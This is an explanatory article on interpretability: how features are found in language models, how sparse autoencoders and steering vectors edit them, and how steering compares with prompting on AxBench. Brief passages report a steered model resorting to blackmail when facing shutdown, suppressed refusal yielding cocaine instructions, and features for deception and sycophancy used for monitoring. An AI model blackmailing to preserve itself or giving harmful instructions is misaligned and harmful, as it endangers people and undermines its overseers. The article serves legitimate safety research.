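# Steering language models through their internal features, and what interpretability can show regulators

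## What is a feature inside a language model?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining the numbers it computes between input and output. Most of the work now concerns large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers look for features, patterns in these numbers that stand for concepts such as a city, a programming error, or a refusal to answer. To change what a model writes, they also edit these patterns while it runs, a practice they call steering.

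The same work matters to auditors and regulators. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, points out that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Testing a model's answers can confirm that it has an ability, but not that it lacks one. Examining the model's internals might, in principle, fill part of that gap.

### From a sentence to the next token

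Before a language model processes the unfinished sentence "The capital of France is", software splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, probably five in this case. The model then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers from a table it learned in training. In a large model, each vector contains thousands of numbers. *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts* (Lee, 2024) compares such a vector to latitude and longitude. Two numbers locate a point on the earth's surface, and a few thousand locate a point in a space where related words such as "cat" and "dog" lie close together.

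The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the dominant design for language models, each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text. At the position of "is", it computes a weight for each token so far and mixes in information from the tokens with high weights. The vector there initially represented only the word "is", but now also carries information about France and capitals.

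The other part, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a much longer list and applies a simple function to each entry. In the original transformer this function is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A second matrix then shortens the result to the vector's original length. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron. According to Barez and colleagues, MLPs often retrieve facts, so this is a likely place for "Paris" to enter the computation.

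Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it. With h for the vector as it enters a layer, and leaving out some rescaling steps, the layer computes:

`h' = h + Attention(h)`

`h_next = h' + MLP(h')`

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. Because every step is an addition, the residual stream at any depth equals the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Researchers can therefore split an activation into the contributions of separate parts of the model. For the same reason, a vector that they add from outside also passes to the later layers.

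After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. "Paris" should have the highest probability. The software appends it to the text and repeats the whole process for each further token until the reply is complete.

### Concepts as directions

Researchers usually assume that many concepts correspond to directions, though nothing in this design forces a concept to be in any particular place. A direction is a fixed set of proportions among the numbers in an activation. Lee gives the classic example of subtracting the vector for France from the vector for Paris. The difference is a vector that leads from a country to its capital, so adding it to Italy gives Rome and adding it to Japan gives Tokyo. The proportions among the numbers in this vector represent "capital of", rather than any single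 number.

Researchers measure how strongly an activation points along a direction by multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the products. Suppose activations had only two numbers and the direction for some concept were (0.6, 0.8). An activation of (3, 4) scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, so the concept is strongly present. An activation of (4, −3) has the same length but scores zero.

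The claim that concepts work this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. In the strong version, every concept has its direction, and an activation is roughly a weighted sum of such directions. In the weak version, only some concepts have one. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak version and substantial evidence against the strong one, since some representations lie along curved surfaces and others spread over several interacting subspaces. They treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

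Researchers apply the hypothesis when they train a probe on a model's activations to detect a property. A probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression. To build one for French text, for example, researchers run the model on many passages in French and many in other languages, record the activation at a chosen layer for each passage, and fit weights that separate the two groups. The weights form a direction. On a new passage, the probe computes the score described above, adds a constant, and converts the total into a probability that the text is French.

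Probes take little compute and often work well. But a successful probe shows only that the information is present in the activations, in a form that a simple classifier can detect. The model may not use it. Barez and colleagues therefore use a stricter definition of "feature": the pattern has to predict the concept, and changing the pattern has to change the behaviour that goes with the concept. They add that a pattern that meets both conditions may still be one of several representations of the same concept. For example, researchers have found a single direction that pushes a model towards or away from refusing requests, but refusal may also be represented elsewhere in the model.

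### Why single neurons looked unreadable

A probe needs a researcher who already knows what to look for. To find out what else is in a model, one would like a list of parts to go through, and the neurons of the MLP are the obvious candidates. The ReLU step acts on each neuron separately, which gives the individual neuron some standing in the computation. (No step in the residual stream singles out individual entries in this way, so there is less reason to expect the 300th number in the stream to mean anything alone.)

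Many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In an older example, from an image model, one neuron fires for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Knowing that one has fired explains little, because any of several unrelated inputs could have caused it.

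The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents many more features than its activations have dimensions. A space with 1,000 dimensions can fit only 1,000 directions at exact right angles to one another, but vastly more at almost right angles. If each feature takes one of those directions, each feature will be spread over many neurons, and each neuron will take part in many features.

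Features can interfere with one another when a model represents more of them than it has neurons. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an explainer on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates this with two neurons that represent five concepts. Each concept is a pair of activations, such as 0.5 and 0 for "dog" or 1 and 0.5 for "apple", and the five pairs form the corners of a pentagon. If "dog" and "heart" are active together, their sum may look like "apple". The arrangement works only if such collisions are rare, so the superposition hypothesis also requires features to be sparse, meaning that most of them are absent from most pieces of text.

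Superposition is one possible explanation for the polysemantic neurons observed in language models, but Bricken and colleagues showed that polysemantic neurons can also arise without it. In their example, a model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and the text has four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts that case perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training to reduce the loss therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even though nothing is in superposition.

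There are newer reasons to doubt the superposition hypothesis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects, which suggests that neurons are a more useful unit than many had assumed. In October 2026, a researcher at the company Goodfire argued that most neurons have one main meaning, as Hindustan Times reported in *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Others continue to build on the hypothesis, including Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*. The question is open, but the main tool for finding features grew out of the hypothesis and makes little sense without it.

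### Sparse autoencoders

If an activation is a sum of a few features from a very large stock, one can try to recover the stock from the activations alone. Neuroscientists and signal engineers had worked on problems of this kind since the 1990s under the name of dictionary learning. The version that caught on for language models is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train separately, on activations they have recorded from the model. It has two steps:

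`f(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)`

`x_hat = W_dec f(x) + b_dec`

Here x is an activation. The encoder matrix W_enc turns it into a longer list, f(x), with one entry for each item, or latent, in the dictionary. ReLU sets negative entries to zero, and after training nearly all entries are zero for any given token. The decoder matrix W_dec has one column per latent, and each column is a direction in activation space. The second equation rebuilds the activation as a constant, b_dec, plus a weighted sum of the few directions whose latents are active.

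Training adjusts both matrices and both constants to make the following quantity small, on average over a great many activations:

`||x − x_hat||² + λ × (sum of the entries of f(x))`

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises activity in the latents, and λ sets their relative weight. The second term uses activity because a count of active latents, though more natural to penalise, stays flat under small adjustments and so gives training no gradient. Researchers also usually fix the length of each decoder column at one. Otherwise training could reduce the penalty without making f(x) sparser, by shrinking every entry of f(x) and lengthening the columns to match.

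The penalty also pulls the values of active latents below what they should be. Later designs avoid this. A "top-k" SAE, for example, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latent values, with k commonly between 32 and 150. SAEs also waste capacity. Barez and colleagues report that 10 to 50 per cent of the latents in a badly tuned SAE never or almost never activate.

*Towards Monosemanticity* made the method well known in October 2023. Bricken and colleagues took about the simplest language model they did not understand, a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons, and trained SAEs on 8 billion of its activations. They argued that the typical latent was far easier to interpret than the typical neuron. They also said that a good dictionary should let people describe when each latent is active, that each latent's effects later in the model should fit that description, and that the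 latents together should account for a good part of what the layer does.

Researchers have since studied much larger models. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) cites reports of as many as 34 million interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring model internals, now lists SAEs for openly available models including Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Llama 3.3 70B.

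The size of a dictionary, such as 34 million, is first of all a setting that the researcher picks. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on the same 512 neurons. Many papers, theirs included, call the latents "features", which rather assumes that each one stands for something. Bricken and colleagues left open whether a model is really made of such units or whether the units are a convenient description after the fact.

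### How a latent gets its label

An SAE does not label the directions it finds. To label one, researchers run a large sample of text through the model, pick out the passages where the corresponding latent is most active, and look for what those passages have in common. With tens of thousands of latents or more, this is too much work to do by hand, so they use another language model to write the labels.

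Latent 9058 in an SAE for Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, is an ordinary example. According to Neuronpedia, Adam Karvonen released the SAE in May 2026. The SAE reads the residual stream at layer 32 and has about 65,000 latents. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, wrote the label on the latent's Neuronpedia page, "James Haley or names like James+last name". The page's examples come from 16,384 passages of 128 tokens each, about two million tokens in all.

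We can't tell from the label whether the latent stands for one man or for a whole class of names. Finding out would require testing it on texts with other Jameses, other Haleys, and "James" without a surname. The top-ranked passages are also little help in understanding what the latent does when it is only weakly active. Labels like this are hypotheses, and nobody has checked most of them individually.

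### Reading and writing

The methods described so far, such as probes and SAEs, only read a model's activations. They are used to find what is in them and don't affect the model's output. Writing means changing the activations while the model runs, for instance by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the residual stream, so that later layers work from the altered values. Anthropic did this publicly in 2024. Lee describes how the company added the direction for the Golden Gate Bridge to Claude's activations at every word, after which the chatbot brought up the bridge whatever the question.

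A direction in a model's activations may be an excellent indicator of some property and yet have no effect when added to them, because later layers don't use it. Adding it may also change the output in a way one wouldn't expect from its label. Measuring a direction therefore supports the claim that the activations contain some information, but showing that this information drives the model's behaviour requires an experiment that changes the activations.

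Features attract people because the same feature might be used both to monitor a model and to change its behaviour. Suppose a model sometimes deceives its users, and researchers find the feature that is active when it does. They could watch for that feature while the model is in use. They could also turn it down to make the model deceive less, and they could explain why this worked, because the feature had produced the deception. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay from October 2026, describes a future in which developers simply deactivate the parts of a model that cheat and deceive, but says the field is very far from it. Barez and colleagues caution that even when an experiment confirms that a mechanism inside a model causes a behaviour, reliable control over that behaviour does not automatically follow.

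## How is a feature found, chosen and edited?

Nearly every steering method ends in the same operation. While the model runs, software takes the activation h at some layer and adds a multiple of a fixed vector v:

`h' = h + α v`

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the model away from the concept. The methods differ mainly in where v comes from, which can be contrasting prompts, an SAE's dictionary, a predictor trained on labelled examples, or the weights of a single neuron.

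### Contrast vectors

The simplest source is a comparison between prompts. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, starts with a set of ordinary prompts and makes a second version of each that brings out some behaviour, for example by adding an instruction to answer in JSON, a format for structured data. The model runs on both versions, and the steering vector for a given layer is the average difference between the activations:

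`v = (1/K) × sum over K pairs of (activation with instruction − activation without)`

The two prompts in a pair share most of their content, so subtracting one prompt's activations from the other's cancels most of it. Averaging over many pairs reduces the effect of incidental differences within any one pair.

Paired prompts are convenient but not necessary. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) used vectors for 500 concepts in Gemma 3 27B, an openly available Google model. To compute each vector, the researchers gave the model the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept word, took the activation at the last token, and subtracted the average activation for 100 unrelated nouns. In most experiments they added the vector at layer 37 with α = 4.

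A contrast vector picks up every consistent difference between the two sets of prompts, including those the researcher did not intend. Gemma 2 9B met the JSON requirement in 98 per cent of test cases with Xie's JSON vector added, although the prompts did not ask for JSON. But every answer began with "fastjson", the name of a software library. When Xie put that word in the prompt instead, the results were worse, so the vector contained more than that word. It is hard to tell what else it contained, because the vector is only a list of numbers.

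### Clamping an SAE latent

An SAE already contains steering directions. To strengthen whatever latent i represents, a researcher can use its decoder column, d_i, as the steering vector.

Adding a multiple of d_i shifts every token by the same amount. Clamping instead sets the latent to the same value c at every token, however active it was before:

`x' = x + (c − f_i(x)) d_i`

f_i(x) is the latent's current value. Suppose an activation has three numbers, x = (2, 0, 1), and the latent's direction is d = (0, 0.6, 0.8). The current value is 2 × 0 + 0 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. To clamp it to 5, we add 4.2 times d, since 5 − 0.8 = 4.2. This adds (0, 2.52, 3.36) and gives x' = (2, 2.52, 4.36). The value along d is now 0.6 × 2.52 + 0.8 × 4.36 = 5, and the first number stays at 2 because d has a zero there. Clamping to zero, which ablates the latent, subtracts 0.8 times d from x and leaves (2, −0.48,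 0.36).

The example treats the latent's value as the dot product of x and d. A real SAE's encoder has its own weights, so running it again on x' would probably not return exactly 5, and the values of some other latents might change too.

Researchers also choose whether to keep the part of the activation that the SAE cannot rebuild. The clamping formula keeps it, since it starts from x itself. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, use a variant in which they encode x, raise one latent, and pass the decoder's output on to the next layer. This discards whatever the SAE missed. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, report that their SAEs explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet, so up to about a third of the variance could be lost this way.

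### Golden Gate Claude

The best-known case of steering with a latent comes from Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet, published on 21 May 2024. Researchers had already steered models by other methods, but nobody knew whether SAEs, which Bricken and colleagues had tried on a one-layer model, would work on a large commercial one. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the residual stream halfway through Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token. In the largest SAE, about 65 per cent of the latents stayed at zero over a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million that were active at least once.

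Latent 31,164,353 in that dictionary was active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge and on pictures of it, although the researchers had trained the SAE on text alone. To check the labels of latents like this one, they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well each label fitted the text that activated the latent, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). They also changed the latents' values to see whether the model's behaviour changed accordingly. Anthropic then turned up the bridge latent for Golden Gate Claude, the public demonstration that Lee describes.

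The demonstration made steering easy to understand, but it was a favourable case. A bridge has a name and a small set of associated words, so anyone could easily see whether the steering had worked. Templeton and colleagues explain that they picked the bridge latent and three others because these were easy to interpret, and that the four do not represent the dictionary as a whole. They were also careful about latents with more alarming labels, such as deception and power-seeking. Changing the values of these latents affected the model's output. But as Templeton and colleagues point out, knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things, and a latent for any of the three might be labelled "deception".

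### Concept vectors from the Recursive Feature Machine

Researchers using an SAE search an existing dictionary for the concept they want, which may not be there. Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues start from the concept instead in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025). Their method, published in *Science* in February 2026, uses an algorithm called the Recursive Feature Machine (RFM).

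One way to find a feature starts with a set of labelled prompts. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, describe how to build such a set for the concept "fear of marriage". They take 400 general statements, such as "Money can't buy happiness", and ask the model for its thoughts on each. In half of the prompts, they first tell the model to personify someone who is afraid of marriage. They record one activation per prompt at every layer and label it 1 if the prompt included that instruction and 0 if not.

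At each layer, the RFM then learns to predict the label from the activation. It begins with kernel ridge regression, a method that predicts the label of a new activation from those of the training activations, giving more influence to the similar ones. Next it computes the gradient of the prediction at each training activation, that is, how fast the prediction would rise with a small increase in each number. It combines the gradients into one matrix:

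`M = average of g gᵀ over the training activations`

Here g is a gradient, written as a column, and g gᵀ is the square table of products of every pair of its entries. Directions that matter to the prediction have large values in M. The algorithm uses M to redefine similarity, so that differences along those directions count for more, and fits the predictor again. After several rounds, it takes the top eigenvector of M, the direction along which the prediction is most sensitive on average, as the layer's concept vector.

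The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, so d and −d fit equally well, but the wrong choice would suppress the concept instead of promoting it. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) chooses the sign of each RFM vector so that scores along it rise with the labels. Beaglehole and colleagues steer the model by adding the vectors at nearly every layer.

The researchers tried the method on 512 concepts in five classes. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* lists fears of insects and buttons, experts such as a medievalist, boastful moods, a fondness for Boston, and the persona of Ada Lovelace among the examples. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, the procedure took less than a minute on one graphics processor and used fewer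 than 500 training examples per concept. When the researchers added the conspiracy-theorist vector, a model explained an image of the Earth as part of a NASA plot to hide that the planet is flat. When they turned refusal down, a model gave instructions for using cocaine. They worked with open models such as Llama and DeepSeek and could not test the method on closed ones such as Claude.

Radhakrishnan told MIT News that the results show models contain these concepts, though not all are "actively exposed". The training prompts complicate this a little because they contrast a model told to play a part with one that isn't. The resulting vector may therefore partly represent the instruction to play someone who fears marriage, and not only the fear.

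Small choices in the procedure also greatly affect whether steering works. A prompt for Llama 3.1 8B ends with four tokens that introduce the reply: a marker that opens the speaker's name, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the name, and a line break. Each token has its own activation at every layer, and the researcher has to choose which token to train on. Davarmanesh and colleagues found that steering succeeded for 75 per cent of the fears with the opening marker, but only 10 per cent with the closing marker. For moods, the closing marker did better, at 99 per cent compared with 73 per cent. The *Science* paper had used the closing marker throughout, and that choice worked for 49 per cent of the 512 concepts.

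Choosing one of four tokens at each of 32 layers gives 4³² possible combinations, too many to try. Davarmanesh and colleagues instead chose the token at each layer with the highest attention weights on the added instruction. Success rose to 78 per cent, and two further refinements brought it to about 95 per cent. Hundreds of concepts that had looked impossible to steer could be steered with a better vector, so a failed attempt at steering is weak evidence that a model lacks a concept.

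### Neurons as ready-made vectors

Each MLP neuron already adds a vector to the residual stream. This vector is the neuron's column in the MLP's second matrix, multiplied by the neuron's value. Changing the value from a to a' therefore adds (a' − a) times the column. If the column were (0, 3, 4), raising the value by 0.84 would add (0, 2.52, 3.36), the same edit as in the clamping example.

Researchers can find the right neurons by comparing each neuron's values on contrasting prompts, or by using gradients to estimate how much it contributes to a given answer. Arora and colleagues used gradients. Some of their questions required the model to identify a city's state and then that state's capital. They found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as identifying the state, and changed the model's output by steering them. Neurons are part of the model itself, so editing them avoids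 the reconstruction loss that SAEs cause. But if a neuron has several meanings, turning it up promotes all of them.

### Where to add the vector, and how much of it

Researchers choose the layer by rule of thumb, or try several and keep the best. *Steering Awareness* (2025), a study of whether models can detect steering, adds its vectors about two thirds of the way through, at layer 28 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B and layer 54 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. It justifies this choice by citing earlier work that found high-level meanings in the middle and late layers. Xie used layer 31 of the same Gemma model.

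The strength is harder to set, and values from one method don't transfer to another because the vectors differ in length. The contrast vectors in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* average about 4,700 in length, so a strength of α = 4 changes the model's activations by a very large amount. Xie used a weight of 2 for contrast vectors and 200 for SAE directions in the same experiments.

If α is too small, nothing visible happens. If it is too large, the text falls apart, often into one repeated word. Xie got "Since Since Since" when steering a Gemma model towards step-by-step reasoning with a constant α. One remedy is to begin with a strong push and let it fade:

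`α_t = α / (1 + ωt)^k`

t is the number of tokens written so far, and ω and k control how fast the steering strength falls. In the arithmetic experiments, the strength started at 400 or 600 and fell to about 1 after eight or nine tokens. By then the model had begun to reason step by step and could continue without steering.

Xie also shrinks the edited activation back to its original length. In the worked example, x has length 2.24 and x' has length 5.42, so this step multiplies every number in x' by about 0.41, giving (0.83, 1.04, 1.80). This lowers the score along d from 5 to about 2.1, and it lowers the first number, which the clamp had not changed, from 2 to 0.83. Rescaling keeps the activation at a size that later layers normally receive, but it weakens everything else the activation represents.

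### Detecting a concept and promoting it

A latent's label usually describes the text that activates it, so it may be a poor guide to what the latent does in steering.

To find latents for an instruction, Xie listed the most active latents at the end of prompts with the instruction, did the same for prompts without it, and removed those that appeared on both lists. For JSON, this left three latents, all with Neuronpedia labels that mention JSON. Steering with them one at a time produced the required format in 44, 26 and 0 per cent of cases. For writing in lower case, it left two latents with labels about things such as audio and punctuation, but each worked in more than 90 per cent of cases.

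Arad and colleagues attribute such results to the difference between input features, which detect a concept in the text so far, and output features, which make the model more likely to write about it. They score each latent on both counts. They first apply the logit lens, a shortcut that multiplies the latent's decoder direction by the matrix that turns the model's final vector into token scores, and keep the 20 highest-scoring tokens. The input score is the share of the latent's top activating tokens that are among these 20.

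For the output score, they give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and turn the latent up strongly. They then find whichever of the 20 tokens now ranks highest among the model's predictions for the next token. If it has rank r and probability p, in a vocabulary of V tokens, they compute:

`(1 − r/V) × p`

The output score is this quantity minus its value without steering, which is close to zero after a neutral opening.

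One latent in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model is active on the word "primary". Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is practically zero. Steering with it at moderate strength had no recognisable effect, and at high strength the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". Another latent, in layer 22, has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at the right strength led the model to write about a girl with messy hair in a crowd, but at too high a strength the model wrote only "hair".

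Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Input features were mostly in the first half of the model and output features in the last third, and few features scored high as both. Those that did tended to promote words that often appear with the concept. For instance, a feature for "contact" made the model write "lenses".

Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average number of listed tokens in a short steered text from about 0.5 to between 1.1 and 1.4. Some of that gain is built in, because the score and the measure of success use the same list of 20 tokens. Filtering also produced large gains on a separate benchmark that does not use the list. But a latent gets a high output score only if it makes particular words more likely straight away. Deception isn't tied to particular words, so a latent that made a model deceptive might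 well get a low score.

### What a latent connects to

An alternative is to look at which later latents a given latent feeds. Purvi Goel and colleagues tried this in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026). Their latents come from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to reproduce what the MLPs add to the residual stream. Two of these latents seem to mean "green". Both are active on the question "What is the color of grass?", and the logit lens gives mostly green-related tokens for both. Suppressing the first leaves the model's answer unchanged, but suppressing the second changes it from "Green" to "Red".

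Because the residual stream is a sum, one can calculate how strongly each latent's direction drives the latents in later layers. Goel and colleagues weight these connections by how the two latents activate together, so that the connections that matter on ordinary text rank highest. The first green latent feeds latents for the hexadecimal colour codes used in web pages. The second feeds latents for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". The researchers therefore suppressed the first latent and asked the model for the hex value of green, and the model gave the code for blue.

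They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents. In each group, only one latent changed the model's answer to a particular prompt when they suppressed it. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the latents in each group by how likely each was to have this effect. A score of 0 would mean Claude always ranked the right latent first, and random guessing would give 0.5. Given only the passages that activate each latent, Claude scored 0.457, hardly better than guessing. Adding the logit-lens tokens improved the score to 0.446, adding the downstream connections instead improved it to 0.381, and adding both improved it to 0.355.

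So the connections help, though even the best score is well above zero. The result for activating passages alone is perhaps more important, since labels are usually based on these passages. But there were only ten groups, and the researchers assembled them from latents that were hard to tell apart. Anthropic asks readers to treat the work like preliminary experiments a colleague describes at a lab meeting.

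Goel and colleagues also applied the method to several latents that seemed to represent desperation. In their test scenario, an AI assistant discovers that it faces shutdown and that the person responsible is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises this as a test and refuses. One latent had connections that suggested acting on desperation, and turning it up made the model resort to blackmail. Turning up the others, whose connections suggested only discussing desperation, did not. A monitor built on one of those would probably have flagged conversations about desperate people.

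### Persona vectors: steering during training

Steering vectors can also play a part in training, as Anthropic showed in 2025 with persona vectors. These are contrast vectors for character traits such as sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them. The procedure needs only a plain-language description of the trait and is otherwise automatic, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The persona vector is the difference between the mean activations with and without the trait, at the layer where steering has the strongest effect.

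Developers can use the vector to monitor a model, or subtract it while the model runs to suppress the trait. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on new data, can change the model's character in unintended ways. To prevent this, developers can add the vector during fine-tuning, even though it pushes the model towards the trait they want to avoid.

This can work because training changes the weights only where a change helps the model fit the data. Suppose the new data contain many flattering answers, and fitting them requires a score of 5 along the sycophancy direction, where the model usually scores 1. Ordinary fine-tuning would change the weights until they produce the missing 4. If the developers instead add the 4 with a vector during training, the weights don't need to change to raise the score, but they can still change to fit the rest of the data. When the developers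 stop adding the vector after training, the score should fall back to about 1.

The reasoning holds only if the vector captures most of what makes the answers flattering. If the model also represents sycophancy in other ways, fine-tuning could still strengthen those representations. Barez and colleagues suspect that the model may represent refusal in more than one way.

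## Does feature steering work as well as prompting or fine-tuning?

Developers already have two standard ways to change what a model writes. To make it mention baseball, they can add an instruction to the prompt or fine-tune the model on answers that mention baseball. Neither method requires looking inside the model, so steering is worth the extra work only if it controls the model at least as well as they do, or does something they cannot.

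Until 2025 there was little evidence either way, because papers on steering tended to compare a few methods on small tasks. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) tested prompting, fine-tuning and eight steering methods side by side, and later studies have adopted the benchmark's scoring.

### How AxBench scores a method

AxBench steers the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, each at two layers. Its 500 concepts come from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for these models. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, generated 72 answers to randomly chosen instructions, working the concept into each answer. The Gemma model generated 72 ordinary answers for contrast. Producing this data costs less than a cent per concept.

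Most of the steering methods learn their vector from these examples. The plain SAE method doesn't need them because it uses the latent whose label supplied the concept.

One of AxBench's two tests is concept detection. Each method scores new passages, and a good method gives higher scores to those that contain the concept. Some of the passages without it are deliberately hard. For example, if the concept is banks in finance, one might mention a river bank. Wu and colleagues report the AUROC, which is the probability that a random passage with the concept scores higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

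In the steering test, the model answers ten everyday instructions per concept, in at most 128 tokens each, while software adds the concept's vector. A judge, which is another language model, gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for how well it includes the concept, how well it responds to the instruction, and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

`score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)`

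If any of the three scores is zero, the overall score is zero. Wu and colleagues try 14 steering strengths, use five of the instructions to pick the best one for each concept, and report the score on the other five.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) includes some steered answers with their scores, which help show what the formula rewards. Jørgensen and Hansen turned up a latent for alcohol and asked Gemma 2 9B how to say "good evening" in French. It answered "Bonsoir" and then warned against drinking too much. The judge gave 2 points for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so the score was 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. When they turned up a latent for China and asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model described Beijing. That answer got 2 points for the concept but none for the instruction, so its overall score was zero.

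So a high score requires the model to work an unrelated topic into an answer that is still useful. This is a reasonable but narrow test of a control method. Steering that completely takes over the model's output scores the same as steering that has no effect. Golden Gate Claude would presumably have lost points whenever it talked about the bridge instead of answering the question.

### Prompting came first

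For the prompting baseline, a language model writes an instruction to include the concept, and the software puts it before the user's request. The fine-tuning baselines train on the 72 answers that contain the concept. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. LoRA, a very common method that needs fewer computing resources, keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices to add to them. LoReFT trains an edit to the activations instead. Wu and colleagues count it as fine-tuning, though it closely resembles steering.

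The table gives the main results. The detection scores are averages over both models, and the steering scores are averages over the two layers of each model.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering, 2B model | Steering, 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.93 | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts only) | – | 0.68 | – |
| LoRA | – | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
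| Contrast vector | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| SAE latent, chosen by label | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| SAE latent, chosen with the examples | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Probe direction | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Fine-tuning is about as good as prompting on the smaller model, but prompting is far ahead on the larger one, because its score rises by half while the other methods' scores hardly change. The larger model is presumably better at following instructions, which directly helps prompting.

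An answer scores at least 1 if it gets at least one point on each count, and 0 otherwise. An average of 0.17 therefore means that at least 83 per cent of the answers steered with SAE latents scored 0. Even with prompting, at least 28 per cent of the smaller model's answers scored 0.

On AxBench, a direction that detects a concept well is usually poor at steering toward it. The contrast vector and the probe detect concepts slightly better than prompting, which here means asking the judge model whether the passage contains the concept. But the probe comes last in the steering table. Wu and colleagues also used the labelled examples to find the SAE latent that best detects each concept. This raised detection from 0.70 to 0.92 but made steering slightly worse.

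The detection test is also easier than it looks. A classifier that only counts words, with no access to the model, reaches an AUROC of 0.91. Wu and colleagues attribute this to statistical quirks in model-generated text. They also ran a harder version in which only about 1 per cent of the passages contained the concept, which is closer to what a monitor would face in practice. They scored it with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses cases or raises false alarms. At layer 10 of the smaller model, the contrast vector's F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.71, and the SAE's fell from 0.77 to 0.28.

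Wu and colleagues' own steering method, ReFT-r1, comes closest to fine-tuning. It learns a single direction w for each concept. During training, it computes the dot product of w with the activation at every token, sets negative values to zero, averages the k highest values, and adds w multiplied by that average to the activation at every token. Training then adjusts w to make the model more likely to write the example answers. The same direction therefore has to both detect the concept and promote it.

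Training a vector on the desired output is not enough by itself. The supervised steering vector, another method in the comparison, is trained only that way, and its average steering score was 0.03. Wu and colleagues suggest that ReFT-r1 may work because it learns detection and steering together, but the two methods also differ in other ways. For example, only ReFT-r1's vector has a fixed length.

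The comparison favoured SAEs in one respect, because every concept came from the label of an existing latent. But if the label is wrong, the benchmark tests the latent on a concept it doesn't represent. Wu and colleagues accept that the poor results partly reflect the labels, which tend to describe single words and miss more abstract concepts. For the smaller model, they also had to use SAEs trained on Gemma before instruction tuning, because none existed for the instruction-tuned version they steered.

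### Better latents and better labels

Arad and colleagues found that steering with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) works considerably better when researchers discard latents that have little effect on the model's output. Jørgensen and Hansen also replaced the latents' labels.

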